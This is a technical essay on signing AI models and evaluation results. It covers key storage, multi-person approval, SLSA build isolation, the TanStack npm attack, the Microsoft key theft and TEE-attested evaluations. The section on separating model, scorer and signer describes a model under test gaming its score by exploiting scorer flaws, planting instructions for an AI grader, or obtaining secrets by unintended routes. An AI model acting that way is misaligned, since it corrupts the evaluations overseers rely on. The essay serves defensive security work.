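An evaluation score applies only to the exact model tested. Suppose an outside tester signs the statement "Assistant 5 refused 97 per cent of the requests in our weapons test". The developer then fine-tunes the model to make it less cautious, which lowers the refusal rate to 60 per cent, and releases the result as Assistant 5. The tester's signature still passes verification because nobody has altered the statement, and customers will reasonably assume the 97 per cent figure describes the model they downloaded.

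This could happen without dishonesty, for instance if the release team doesn't know which version the tester received. As with Llama 4 Maverick, including the hash of the tested model in the statement would let customers see the difference.

The hash should cover more than the weights, because a new tokenizer or prompt template can also change the score. *PAL*M* (2026), which describes a system for attesting to facts about large generative models, ties each result to the model, the tokenizer and the test data. *Attestable Audits* (2025) also includes the test code. Its test result identifies the version of the model that was tested. If that version is quantized, separate evidence shows which original it came from.

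*Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) proposes a fuller record for research papers, with hashes of the code and configuration, hardware details, the reported scores and a hash of the program's printed output. An independent service with no stake in whether the paper is accepted would hold the signing key. The table below adapts these proposals to safety tests and adds the details a reader needs to interpret a score.

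| Field | What to record | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | One hash for the complete manifest, including the tokenizer and templates | Someone attaches the score to another model |
| Evaluation code | Version and hash of the test program and scorer | A more lenient scorer produces the result |
| Dataset | Version and hash of the test set | Someone passes off an easier test as the original |
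| Settings | Prompts, random seeds, available tools, number of attempts, and whether safeguards were on | Readers compare scores from different conditions |
| Result | Score, number of tests, excluded runs, and a hash of the raw outputs | Auditors can't match the score to the original outputs |
| Date | When the tests ran | Readers can't tell whether the test came before a known leak or correction |
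| Evaluator | Who ran the tests, and who signed if that was someone else | Readers mistake the developer's own test for an independent one |

The settings can affect a score as much as the choice of model. For example, AISI had switched off GPT-6 Astra's safeguards, and a reader who wasn't told this could mistake the results for measurements of the public product.

An evaluator can include the hash of a secret test set with each score without publishing the questions. Customers can then check that two scores came from the same test set, and an auditor with access can confirm which one it was. Customers still have to trust the evaluator or auditor to judge whether the questions are good. They also have to trust the evaluator to enter the right hashes, unless a program in a TEE does so.

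Evaluators should sign statements about their results separately from the release manifest, because results often arrive later and an outside tester needs to use its own key. Several testers can each sign a statement about the same model hash without asking the developer to sign the release again.

### Maturity levels and adoption

The coalition describes three levels of maturity for model signing. At level 1, basic artefact integrity, a developer signs the model's files so customers can tell who signed them and whether anyone has changed them since. Level 2, signature chaining and lineage, adds signed links between a model and the datasets or earlier models it came from. Level 3 adds structured records of how the developer made the model and how it performed, so software can automatically check these records against an organisation's rules.

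Developers at different levels have to work together. A company at level 3 may fine-tune a base model from a supplier that signs only the files. The company can record its own work in full, but it can't reconstruct the base model's missing history, and it should note that gap in its records.

The levels describe what a developer records but cover little about how hard it would be to get a false record signed. A company could produce detailed level 3 records using a signing service that approves every request. A level 1 signature from a well-protected service may be worth more to a buyer.

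NVIDIA is the clearest example of adoption, having signed its own NGC models since March 2025. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, signed versions carry a badge, and customers can check them with the open-source OMS tool. The signing NVIDIA describes is mainly level 1. Its example of the badge shows a version of Llama 3.1, which Meta developed, so NVIDIA's signature identifies a model's publisher but not necessarily who trained it.

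NVIDIA instructs customers to download the certificate from the NGC service itself. An attacker who took over that service might be able to replace the certificate along with the model and signature. Customers can reduce this risk by confirming the certificate through another channel and keeping a copy for later checks.

Model hubs could also sign on behalf of their users. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype on Kaggle, Google's platform for sharing models and datasets, that signs each model during upload with the uploader's identity. The hub then checks the signature and displays the result. This requires almost no effort from the uploader, but the signature can't reveal changes made between training and upload. OpenSSF lists Kaggle and NGC as hubs that have integrated OMS, although it also calls the Kaggle work an experiment.

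Hugging Face is a more important case because so many developers publish there. When the first stable version of the signing tool came out in April 2025, Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues wrote in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (2025) that neither Kaggle nor Hugging Face showed users whether an uploaded model matched the one its developer had trained. Sigstore named both as places where its tool could run automatically. There is no clear evidence that Hugging Face has since added this feature.

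It is also unclear how many other large developers sign their models. Some may sign them for internal use without announcing it, and companies that offer a model only over the internet give customers no files to check.

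## Storing signing keys and approving their use

A developer that signs its models and test results has to decide where to store the signing key and who can use it. The OMS format leaves both decisions to the developer. According to the Coalition for Secure AI, OMS works with conventional keys and certificates and with the short-lived certificates that Sigstore issues.

### Key files, hardware modules and short-lived certificates

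The simplest way to store a signing key is as a file among the secrets of the pipeline, the automated system that builds and publishes releases. The release job reads the file whenever it needs a signature. Any other code that runs in the same job can read it too, including code from a malicious dependency. An attacker who copies the file once can then sign altered models on another machine, where the developer keeps no log.

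A stolen copy of a signing key works until the certificate expires or verifiers start rejecting the key. A public key without a certificate has no expiry date. Even expiry may not end the damage, because if an attacker signs a file and gets a timestamp for it before the certificate expires, the signature can pass verification for years.

An HSM keeps the signing key inside the device, so there is no key file to copy. The release job sends the HSM the hash of a manifest and gets a signature back. The key can still be misused, because the HSM cannot determine from a 32-byte hash whether the files behind it are the tested model or an altered one. It signs for anyone who has permission to send requests, including an attacker who has taken over an authorised account or job.

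The developer is still better off with an HSM than with a key file. The attacker can sign only while they have access, and closing the account ends that access. If the attacker can't tamper with the HSM's log, the developer can also use it to work out which signatures to withdraw. The hardware can fail, so the developer needs a backup of the key, but keeping that backup on an ordinary disk would bring back the problems of a key file.

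With short-lived certificates, individual signers have no lasting key to steal. In Sigstore's design for a training job, the process runs as follows:

1. The job obtains an identity token, a signed statement from a login service that names the job or the developer running it.
2. It generates a new key pair and sends the public key and the token to Sigstore's certificate authority.
3. The authority checks the token and issues a certificate that binds the public key to that identity. The certificate lasts only long enough to sign one model.
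4. The job signs the manifest and discards the signing key.
5. A transparency log stores the signature and certificate. The log entry shows that the job signed while the certificate was valid, so verifiers can still accept the signature after it expires.

The verifier specifies the identity it expects and the login service that should have authenticated it, rather than a particular key. The signing job should finish hashing a very large model before requesting the certificate, because hashing could take longer than the certificate lasts.

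A key from a finished job is almost useless to a thief. An attacker gains more by authenticating as the job, either with a stolen identity token or by controlling the job itself, because they can then request a new certificate. The login service and the certificate authority also become more attractive targets, because an attacker could use either to impersonate every signer. Sigstore presents the log as a defence against a rogue insider who signs in the company's name, but this works only if someone at the company reads the log.

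| Arrangement | What an attacker must steal | How long it stays useful | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key file in a pipeline | One copy of the file | Until the certificate expires or verifiers reject the key | Every job, machine and backup that holds the file |
| Key in an HSM | An account or job that can send signing requests | Until the developer withdraws its access | Authorised accounts, administrators and key backups |
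| Short-lived certificate | An identity token, or control of the account or job that obtains one | Usually minutes or hours for a token, and until someone notices for an account or job | The login service, the certificate authority and the jobs themselves |

Sigstore recommends its own signing method as the default for every machine-learning pipeline. The method suits training and evaluation well, because a developer may run thousands of jobs and would otherwise have to give each one access to a shared key. An HSM suits releases better, because they are few enough for people to approve individually. Developers have little reason to keep a release key in a file.

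### A root key and limited keys beneath it

A developer with several signing keys can organise them in a hierarchy like a certificate authority's, with a root key that signs certificates for the rest. The developer needs the root key only rarely, perhaps once a year, so it can keep the key in an HSM with no network connection.

The CA/Browser Forum, an industry body of certificate authorities and software makers such as browser vendors, sets rules for how commercial certificate authorities handle their root keys. Its *Code Signing Baseline Requirements* (2026) forbid using a root key to sign software. The key may sign only certificates and a few maintenance records, such as replies about whether a certificate is still valid. To create a root key, staff must follow a written script while an outside auditor watches or a camera records them. Several people take part under "split knowledge",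 so no single person holds everything needed to reconstruct the key.

An AI developer could use a hierarchy like this one, in which the replacement intervals are only illustrative:

| Key | What it signs | Who or what can use it | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | Certificates for the other keys | Several officers together, offline | Every few years |
| Release | Manifests of published models | The release service, after several people approve | Yearly |
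| Evaluation | Statements of test results | The evaluation team's service | Yearly, or a new key for each job |
| Training | Records of training runs | The training service, without a person approving each record | A new key for each job |

Cooper and colleagues add that keys for development work should not lead back to the production root. An AI developer could use such keys to sign the intermediate versions of a model that it saves during training, so that customers' software would not accept a leaked version as a release.

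Using one key for all three kinds of record would be simpler, but each record would then be only as secure as the key's least protected use. The training service has to sign without waiting for a person, so automated requests would have to be able to use the shared key. An attacker who took over a training job could then get an unapproved release manifest signed. The release team could also write its own test results and sign them as if they came from the evaluators. If someone stole the key, the developer would have to withdraw its releases, evaluations and training records together.

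Separate keys help only if verifiers enforce the separation. The verifier needs a rule that a release manifest must be signed with the release key, so that it rejects a valid signature from the training key. A standard code-signing certificate doesn't supply this rule because it identifies only the publisher. Software that checks only the publisher's name couldn't distinguish between three such certificates issued to one company. A developer that runs its own certificate authority can put each key's role in its certificate and tell customers which role to require.

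Scheduled replacement limits how long a stolen key works and how much the developer has to withdraw. Verifiers must still keep the old public key, because people may run a model for years after its release. The forum's rules for timestamp authorities handle a similar problem. A timestamp certificate can last up to 135 months, more than 11 years, but the authority may sign with the matching key only for the first 15 months. If the certificate lasts longer than 15 months, the authority must remove the key from its HSM within 18 months of issue, in a deletion ceremony with at least two witnesses. A model developer could do the same with each year's release key and have verifiers reject any signature timestamped after the key was retired.

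### The theft of a Microsoft signing key

The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government body that investigated major cyber incidents, found that Microsoft had failed to replace an old key or restrict it to its intended purpose (*Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion*, 2024).

In May 2023 Storm-0558, a hacking group that the US Cyber Safety Review Board links to the Chinese government, began breaking into email accounts with a key it had obtained. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 to sign login tokens. Mail servers use these tokens to identify users, so the group could forge them and enter accounts without a password. It reached the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US Commerce Secretary, and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

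Microsoft had intended to retire the key in March 2021. It replaced keys in its consumer login system by hand, and it stopped replacing them altogether that year after a major cloud outage linked to the process. Staff got no automated alert that an old key was still active, so the key, which dated from 2016, could still sign working tokens in 2023.

The key belonged to the consumer system and should have worked only for personal email, but the mail system also accepted it for government accounts. Microsoft had responded to customers' requests by listing the valid keys for consumer and business accounts in one place without adequately updating the token-checking software to distinguish between them. The board concluded that without this error, the intrusion would not have affected the State Department, the Commerce Department or any other business customer. A model verifier would make the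 same mistake if it downloaded a list of a developer's public keys and accepted any of them for any claim.

The board also concluded, surely correctly, that the 2016 key would not have been valid in 2023 if Microsoft had kept replacing its keys. The attack might still have succeeded, because neither Microsoft nor the board could establish how or when the group obtained the key. If the group had lasting access to where Microsoft kept its keys, it could have taken the replacement too. A check on the key's purpose would have protected business accounts however the key was stolen.

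Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses about the theft. In September 2023 it announced that the key had probably leaked in a crash dump, a file that a computer saves when a program fails. It soon realised that it hadn't found a crash dump containing the key, but it did not correct the announcement until March 2024. It lacked the logs that could have shown how the key was stolen. The State Department, a Microsoft customer, discovered the intrusion using extra logging it had paid for and an alert it had written itself.

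The board recommends that cloud companies log all access to signing keys and keep the logs until at least two years after the key expires. It suggests ten years or more for some valuable logs. The longer period seems better for a release key, because a customer may question a model's signature long after the developer has retired the key.

The board also recommends replacing signing keys automatically, for example monthly, and isolating them in hardware security modules (HSMs) where feasible. Monthly replacement makes sense for keys that sign login tokens, which people use briefly. A release key that signs six models a year would need twelve replacements, so a yearly schedule with an automatic warning seems more sensible. The board accepts that conventional HSMs may not be viable at some scales, but Microsoft has more than a billion customers, and few AI developers could claim the same difficulty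 in signing their releases.

Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025) describes how the company has since moved the login keys into HSMs and isolated areas of Windows, and now replaces them automatically. Microsoft also moved the consumer signing service into confidential virtual machines, which run inside a TEE. By November 2025, it had done the same for about 95 per cent of the machines that sign for its business login system. These are the company's own reports. The changes should make keys harder to steal, but mail servers and other verifiers still have to check what each key is for.

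### Requiring three of five approvers

A release service needs a rule for when it may send a request to the HSM. If the rule requires approval from any three of five named people, an attacker has to compromise three of them, and the company can still publish a model when two of the five are away.

Let *p* be the probability that an attacker has compromised a particular approver's credential in a given period, and assume that the five cases are independent. The probability that the attacker holds at least three is

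10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵.

The three terms are the probabilities that exactly three, four and five credentials are compromised. There are ten ways to choose three people from five and five ways to choose four. With *p* = 5 per cent, the terms are 0.001128, 0.000030 and 0.0000003, which add up to about 0.12 per cent. With a single approver, the attacker's chance would be 5 per cent.

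The same method gives the probability that too few people are available. If each approver is available 90 per cent of the time, approval fails when only two, one or none can be reached:

10(0.9)²(0.1)³ + 5(0.9)(0.1)⁴ + (0.1)⁵ = 0.00856,

or about 0.86 per cent. Other rules give different balances:

| Approvals required | Attacker has enough credentials | Too few people available |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 5% | 10% |
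| 2 of 2 | 0.25% | 19% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.7% | 2.8% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.86% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 8.1% |

A three-of-five approval rule is harder to attack and delays fewer releases than a two-of-three rule. A four-of-five rule is much harder to attack but would delay about one release in twelve. That risk of delay may be acceptable for a planned launch, but less so for the emergency replacement of a stolen key.

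These figures depend on independence, which real companies rarely achieve. The five approvers probably sign in through the same login service and click a button on the same web page. An attacker who controls the page can submit five approvals at once. If *q* is the probability that someone has compromised this shared software, the attacker's total chance becomes

*q* + (1 − *q*) × 0.00116.

With *q* = 1 per cent, the result is 1.1 per cent, almost ten times the original figure. Requiring a fourth approver would reduce it only to about 1.0 per cent, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from the software. A forged login token like those Storm-0558 made could have the same effect if the approval page accepted it.

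The shared page could also show honest approvers the hash of the tested model while submitting the hash of another. To prevent this, each approver could hold a separate key on a hardware token, check the manifest's hash with a tool that doesn't depend on the approval page, and sign that hash. The signer would then check for three valid signatures itself instead of relying on the page to count approvals. The approvers would no longer all depend on the page, but they may still have laptops managed by the same IT department or rely on the same mistaken summary of the safety tests.

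Administrators who can change the approval rule also need limits, so any change to it should require at least as many approvals as a release. Cooper and colleagues recommend having different people administer the signing service and submit files. Training and evaluation records are too numerous to approve individually, so the people who approve releases can instead approve the program that produces the records and any later changes to it.

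### Which code-signing rules apply to models

The CA/Browser Forum's current rules, dated June 2026, bind certificate authorities whose root keys come installed in widely used software. The authorities pass many of the requirements on to their customers by contract. The rules define "code" as any contiguous set of bits that someone can sign with a code-signing certificate. A model's manifest fits that definition, so a developer that signs one with a publicly trusted code-signing certificate has to follow the rules.

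The rules do not cover a company that runs its own certificate authority only for internal purposes, so they would usually not apply to training records that never leave the company. Cooper and colleagues' paper for NIST is non-binding guidance that a developer can apply to any kind of certificate.

| Requirement or recommendation | Source | Application to models |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the signing key in a certified hardware module (since June 2023) | CA/Browser Forum | Required with a public certificate, and sensible for any release key |
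| Limit new certificates to 460 days (since March 2026, previously 39 months) | CA/Browser Forum | Required with a public certificate, and a reasonable upper limit for replacing other release keys |
| Log all access and configuration changes when a cloud service holds the key | CA/Browser Forum | Required with a public certificate, and useful for every key |
| Keep keys on an isolated machine with few other programs | Cooper and colleagues | Applies directly to release and evaluation keys |
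| Store logs so that a break-in can't overwrite old entries | Cooper and colleagues | Applies directly, especially where evaluators sign large numbers of records |

If a job kept its temporary key in ordinary memory, Sigstore's method would not meet the forum's hardware requirement, so a developer couldn't use that key with a publicly trusted code-signing certificate. The method is no less secure for its purpose, because it relies on the key's short life instead of on hardware.

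A signing service can meet the CA/Browser Forum's rules without a person approving each release. The rules require the service to use multi-factor authentication or server-to-server authentication, so an automated job with the right credentials can be enough. The rules are meant to identify the publisher and do not distinguish release manifests from evaluation statements, so an AI developer has to make that distinction in its own signing policy.

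## Separating the signer from build, training and evaluation jobs

Malicious code in an automated job can use any signing credentials the job holds, so the job that produces an artefact must not be able to reach any key, token or account that can obtain a signature. The job must not be able to write its own provenance either. Otherwise it could name a dataset it didn't use, and a well-protected key would sign the false record.

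### SLSA Build Levels 2 and 3

The software industry has turned this rule into detailed requirements in SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a framework for protecting software on its way from source code to the customer. A build turns source code into a package. SLSA separates the build steps, which the developer writes, from the platform's control plane, which starts each build and records what it ran. An attacker who slips code into a build controls the steps, so the protection depends on how well the platform isolates the control plane from them.

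At SLSA Build Level 1, provenance exists but is trivial to forge. At Level 2, builds run on a hosted platform rather than on someone's workstation, and the platform generates and signs the provenance. This exposes tampering after the build. It also stops an impostor who registers a similar package from producing provenance that points to the real project. However, Level 2 sets no minimum strength for the barrier between the build steps and the provenance, so a build can qualify even if that barrier is easy to attack.

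Level 3 adds isolation. The platform must guarantee that:

- no build can reach the platform's secrets, such as the key that signs provenance;
- builds that run at the same time cannot influence one another;
- each build starts in a fresh environment that no earlier build could have altered;
- no build can put false entries in a cache that another build uses (a cache stores files from earlier jobs so that later jobs can reuse them);
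- nobody can influence a running build remotely, unless the provenance records it.

These guarantees must hold even between two builds of the same project. At Level 2, customers have to trust every developer who can influence the build, while at Level 3 they trust the platform instead. Projects on GitHub can currently reach Level 3 by using a shared build script instead of writing their own, but customers then have to trust whoever controls that script.

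### The TanStack attack

On 11 May 2026, between 19:20 and 19:26 UTC, an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. In TanStack's account, written the same day and reproduced in traeai's *Postmortem*, Tanner Linsley traces the attack to three weaknesses and argues that the attacker needed all of them.

TanStack ran its automated jobs on GitHub Actions, GitHub's hosted build service. One job ran code proposed by outsiders, before anyone at TanStack had reviewed it, to measure how it would affect the size of the finished packages. The job's author had anticipated hostile code and given the job read-only permissions, but these didn't cover the cache. The attacker submitted a proposal whose code left altered files in the cache, then removed the changes from the proposal and closed it.

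The files stayed there for almost eight hours. That evening a maintainer accepted an unrelated change, which started the release job, and the job loaded and ran the altered files. The job was allowed to obtain an identity token for publishing on npm, so the attacker's code could too. The project's tests failed and the job skipped its own publishing step, but the attacker's code published the packages directly. A second release job did the same a few minutes later.

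The token also let the attacker obtain a signing certificate from Sigstore. The provenance on the malicious packages was cryptographically valid and correctly named TanStack's repository, its release job and GitHub's build service. The attacker's code was running inside a job in TanStack's publishing workflow. The attacker left the workflow's instructions unchanged, as OSV's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026), a copy of the security advisory, confirms, so TanStack was right in a narrow sense when it stressed that nobody had stolen an npm token or compromised the workflow.

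The malicious packages collected passwords, cloud credentials and other secrets from the machines that installed them. They also added the same malicious code to other packages the victims maintained and republished them. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages*, the security company Socket estimated that one of the TanStack packages had more than 12 million downloads a week. SLSA counts more than 170 further packages in the wider campaign, including some from Mistral AI. Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, had a ransom incident that began with the TanStack packages. Its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) found that the incident reached the company's GitHub environment but not its customers' production systems.

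SLSA's analysis of the attack identifies three isolation requirements that the build platform did not meet. It treats the original configuration mistake as outside the framework's scope.

| What failed | Level 3 requirement | Effect if the platform had met it |
|---|---|---|
| A job running an outsider's code could write to the release job's cache | No build can put false entries in another build's cache | The release job would not have loaded the altered files |
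| The attacker's files survived the first job and ran in a later one | No build can influence the environment of a later build | The release job would have started clean |
| Code inside the release job could obtain the signing identity | No build can reach the platform's signing secrets | The attacker could not have signed provenance for its own packages |
| The project ran unreviewed code in a trusted setting | None | The project has to prevent this itself |

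### Whether the packages had Level 3 provenance

StepSecurity, a security company that investigated the attack, said that the malicious packages carried valid Level 3 attestations. Many reports repeated the claim, including The Hacker News' *Mini Shai-Hulud Worm Compromises TanStack, Mistral AI, Guardrails AI & More Packages* (2026) and one in Infosecurity Magazine. The SLSA project disagrees, saying that npm's built-in provenance reaches Level 2 and that the platform behind the TanStack packages did not meet the isolation requirements of Level 3.

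SLSA's account is more convincing, even though SLSA has an interest in defending its framework. Level 3 forbids one build from corrupting another's cache, and the TanStack attack depended on such corruption. The reports were right that the signatures passed every cryptographic check, but a signature can't establish a level, because the level describes the platform. Someone has to assess the platform first, and verifiers can then accept its signatures as evidence for levels up to the one it achieved.

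This confusion seems to be common. *From 0 to SLSA Level 3*, a slide deck for a software-security talk, claims that most teams who say "SLSA" mean Level 2. If a supplier claims Level 3 provenance, the buyer should ask who assessed the build platform and whether any code in a job can obtain the signing identity.

### What isolation leaves unproven

An isolated platform can show that it faithfully turned particular source code into a particular package but, as SLSA acknowledges, it can't show that the source code was well intended. If a malicious contributor gets a change past the reviewers, a Level 3 platform will build it correctly and sign accurate provenance for it. Model developers have the same problem with data, because a perfectly isolated job can train on a poisoned dataset and still have correct provenance.

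SLSA version 1.2 has a separate Source Track, which records whether a project enforced review of its code and who took part. This makes it harder to slip in a malicious change, though a reviewer can still miss one. The SLSA levels cover only one build at a time, so a Level 3 package may contain dependencies with no provenance.

Customers can't close these gaps by checking provenance more strictly. The malicious TanStack versions would have passed a check that the expected platform had built them from the expected repository. SLSA suggests having independent parties rebuild packages on their own machines and compare the results, but this is rarely practical for a large training run.

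GitHub has since made this kind of attack harder. In June 2026 it stopped less trusted jobs from changing the cache they share with release jobs. It also changed its standard download tool to refuse outsiders' code by default in the situations attackers most often exploit. In May, npm introduced staged publishing, an optional control that lets an automated job upload a package but requires a maintainer to approve it with a second login factor before release. TanStack had identified the lack of any review of individual releases as a weakness of the token-based system.

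TanStack also removed the risky job trigger from its own setup and switched off its caches, according to heise online's *After cyberattacks*. It admitted it had been careless, since GitHub had warned about the problem for years. *A Retrospective Survey of 2024/2025 Open Source Supply Chain Compromises* gives the same kind of trigger as the root cause of an earlier attack on Nx, a build tool.

Malicious packages with valid provenance have continued to appear. Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reported ten malicious versions of another package in August, all with valid provenance. Mascellino's *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (2026) described another case in September.

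### An isolated pipeline for models

The same rule can apply to a pipeline that trains, converts and releases models. The following design is inferred from SLSA's requirements and does not describe any developer's system.

1. The job writes its output to staging storage. Its account can write only to a folder created for that job and has no connection to the signer. The platform that started the job separately records the hashes of the code, datasets and settings it used, so the provenance doesn't depend on the job's own report.
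2. When the job ends, the platform withdraws its write access and locks the folder. Nobody can then replace a file between the check and the signature.
3. A separate checking service reads the files, computes their hashes again and builds the manifest. It compares the manifest with the platform's record and confirms that the required tests and approvals are in place. It never loads the model, because some model formats can run code when a program opens them.
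4. The checking service sends the signer a short request in a fixed format, with fields for the type of record, the manifest's hash, the job's identifier and the approvals. The signer checks the approvers' signatures itself, chooses the key that matches the type of record and writes the statement from these fields. It rejects any request with missing or extra fields.
5. The signer places the signature in an outgoing folder, where a publishing service collects it. The publishing service can release only files with a valid release signature and cannot request signatures. The signer's only outside connections are to the timestamp authority and the transparency log.

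Rehashing adds little time if the storage is fast. It is also stricter than SLSA, which lets a job report the hashes of its own output even at Level 3. That exception is reasonable, because a job under an attacker's control could produce a malicious file and report its correct hash. Rehashing still catches changes made after the job ended.

The fixed format stops an attacker from passing off one type of record as another. If someone submits the hash of a release manifest as a training record, the signer writes the words "training record" into the statement and signs it with the training key, so a customer's software will not accept it as a release.

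The design also changes Sigstore's proposal that a training job request its own short-lived certificate, because malicious code inside the job could then obtain one too, as it did at TanStack. The platform could instead request the certificate after the job finishes. The certificate could still name the job, but the job would have no access to the token used to request it. VirtusLab's *6.7.6 Build Provenance and Attestations* similarly notes that running part of a build does not automatically entitle a machine to sign the release's provenance.

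Under this design, the attacker's code at TanStack could have written malicious files to staging storage but could not have signed or published them. The checking service would have rejected the files because the project's tests had failed. A more careful attacker would have kept the tests passing, and stopping the release would then have depended on a human approver noticing something wrong.

### Long training runs

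Isolating the signer is harder for training than for an ordinary build because a large run can last for months and use thousands of machines. The SLSA specification treats all the machines in a distributed build as one build environment, so an attacker who controls any of them is inside that environment. The platform has to keep the signing identity away from every machine in the cluster, not only the one that saves the finished weights.

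Training jobs also save checkpoints, intermediate copies of the model that a later job can resume from after a failure. The later job depends on files from an earlier one, which seems to break SLSA's rule against one build influencing the next. The developer can resolve this by treating each checkpoint as a declared input. The platform records the checkpoint's hash when the earlier job saves it, and the later job loads the checkpoint only if its hash matches.

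Engineers sometimes log in to a running job to investigate a fault or change a setting. SLSA allows remote influence only if the provenance records it. A model developer could route these changes through the platform, which would record who made each one and when, and could block direct logins to machines in runs that will lead to a release. If an expensive run is failing, blocking logins may be impractical. The provenance should then at least record that someone had direct access, so a verifier can decide whether to accept it.

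### Accounts, networks, administrators and caches

Putting the signer on its own machine achieves little if the training team's administrator can log in to it, or if it loads files from the same cache as the training system. The developer also has to separate the accounts, caches and anything else that would let an attacker get from one system to the other.

| What to separate | Arrangement for models | Basis |
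|---|---|---|
| Accounts | Each job's account can read its inputs and write to one folder, and only the checking service's account can send requests to the signer | SLSA for keeping signing secrets from builds; otherwise analysis |
| Networks | Training and evaluation machines have no route to the signer | Analysis |
| Administrators | The people who run the training cluster cannot change the signer, its rules or its log | Cooper and colleagues for separate roles; otherwise analysis |
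| Caches | Research jobs cannot write to any cache that release jobs read, including prepared datasets and compiled code | SLSA and VirtusLab for builds; analysis for models |
| Dependencies | Release jobs install only packages whose exact hashes someone has approved | Eclipse Foundation for build tools; otherwise analysis |

Even a job that checks hashes can accept a malicious file from a cache. As VirtusLab points out, a hash shows that the job received the file it requested, but not that a trusted party produced it. A developer could limit who can write to the cache, or avoid using a shared cache for release jobs, since releases are infrequent and the extra time is usually acceptable. Preparing a huge training dataset again may be too expensive, so the job that prepares it should have the same protection as the training run.

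Pinning each dependency to a particular hash stops a job from picking up a new version without anyone noticing. The Eclipse Foundation's *Don't become the next Trivy* recommends this for the third-party tools in release jobs, along with the narrowest possible permissions. SLSA doesn't require pinning at Level 3 and mentions it only as a possible requirement for a future Level 4.

Pinning doesn't help if the approved version is already malicious, but waiting before approving new versions reduces this risk. GitHub's automatic update tool now waits three days by default before proposing a new version, except for security fixes. Outside researchers reported the TanStack attack within about half an hour, so a three-day wait would have protected anyone who used it. The wait would not help against malicious code that stays hidden for longer.

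Separation costs money, and each additional service is another system to attack. A developer should therefore have one signing service for the whole company rather than one for each team, in line with SLSA's advice to concentrate trust in a few shared platforms. A small developer may do better to use a hosted platform that someone else has assessed at Level 3 than to build its own.

### Separating the model, the scorer and the signer

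An evaluation needs more separation than a build because the model under test may try to influence the result. Jobs that were supposed to be isolated could all write to the package repository that OpenAI's agents shared before the Hugging Face break-in. TanStack's cache had the same weakness.

The evaluator should therefore run the model, the scorer and the signer in separate environments. No source describes this exact arrangement for signed evaluations, so what follows is analysis.

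An agent being tested needs tools and machines to work with, but it doesn't need access to the answers, the scoring program or the original logs. Its commands can pass through a relay, a small service outside its environment that records each command before carrying it out. The agent can still alter files on its own machine, but not the relay's record. When the run ends, the relay stores the record where the scorer can read but not change it.

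The scorer shouldn't rely on secrets that the agent can work out. If the agent proves its success by retrieving a secret, the evaluator can generate a new random one for each run and keep the scorer's copy outside the agent's environment. This prevents the agent from calculating the secret in advance, but the agent could still obtain it in a way the evaluator didn't intend, so the scorer should also check the relay's record to see how the agent succeeded.

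Separating the scorer from the signer is useful even though the evaluator wrote the scoring program and trusts it, because the scorer has to read whatever the model produced. A model that is good at attacking software may produce output that exploits a flaw in the scorer. When the scorer is another AI model, the output could also contain instructions meant to raise the score. An attacker who took over a scorer that held the signing key could sign any result for any model. Allowing the scorer only to submit results for one model hash and one version of the test limits the damage to that evaluation.

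| Part | Who should run it | What it must not reach |
|---|---|---|
| Model under test | The developer, or an outside tester who has the weights | The answers, scorer, original logs and signer |
| Tools and relay | The evaluation team, or the outside tester | The scorer's secrets and the signer |
| Scorer | The evaluation team for internal results, or the outside tester for independent ones | The signing key and any means of changing the original logs |
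| Signer | A security team that does not answer to the people launching the model, or the outside tester's own service | The model and its tools |

The team that trained the model should not administer the scorer or the signer, because it has the most to gain from a good result. For an independent evaluation, the tester has to keep its own signing key. If the developer hosted the tester's signing service, customers would see the tester's name on a statement that the developer could have written.

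Developers often refuse to hand over their weights, so the tester may only be able to send requests to a model that the developer hosts. The tester can still run the tools, the scorer and the signer, but can't confirm from the answers which weights produced them. Unless a hardware attestation confirms the model's hash, the signed statement should record that the developer supplied it.

Some tests need less separation. A model that answers multiple-choice questions and has no tools can't reach the scorer's files, so separate accounts on one machine may be enough for internal use. Full separation matters most when the model can run code, or when the result will determine whether the developer releases the model.

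## Producing attested records of evaluations and training runs

Developers often refuse to give outside testers their model weights, and a tester may also be unwilling to share a secret test set, because a developer that has seen the questions can train on them. With a trusted execution environment (TEE), each side can send its secret to an isolated program that both have inspected, and the hardware signs a record of what the program did.

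### Running an evaluation inside a TEE

*Attestable Audits*, by Christoph Schnabl and three colleagues at the University of Cambridge, sets out a protocol for this. An auditor and a regulator first agree on the test program and the test data. The evaluation then has five steps:

1. The host machine starts a TEE from a published image, the complete set of software that the TEE will run. Anyone can rebuild the image and work out what its measurement should be.
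2. The program in the TEE generates a new key pair for encryption. The hardware signs an attestation that contains the image's measurement and the new public key.
3. The developer checks the signature against the hardware vendor's key and compares the measurement with that of the image it inspected. It then encrypts the model so that only the program in the TEE can decrypt it, and sends it in. The auditor makes the same checks and sends in the encrypted test program and data.
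4. The program decrypts and hashes what it received. It runs the test in a sandbox, a restricted area that stops malicious code in the test or the model from interfering with the rest of the TEE.
5. The test produces one overall result, such as an accuracy figure. The hardware signs an attestation that ties the result to the hashes of the model and the test. The TEE publishes the attestation in a transparency log and shuts down.

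The first attestation includes the public key because the host carries all the messages. Otherwise, the host could forward a genuine attestation with its own encryption key and then read the weights. Limiting the output to one overall result also means that a malicious test program can leak little of the weights through it.

The hardware has to sign the result together with the hashes, as the text of Laminator describes. The paper's pseudocode is unsafe to implement as written because it gives the hardware only the two hashes to sign and publishes the result separately, so someone could change the published result without invalidating the signature.

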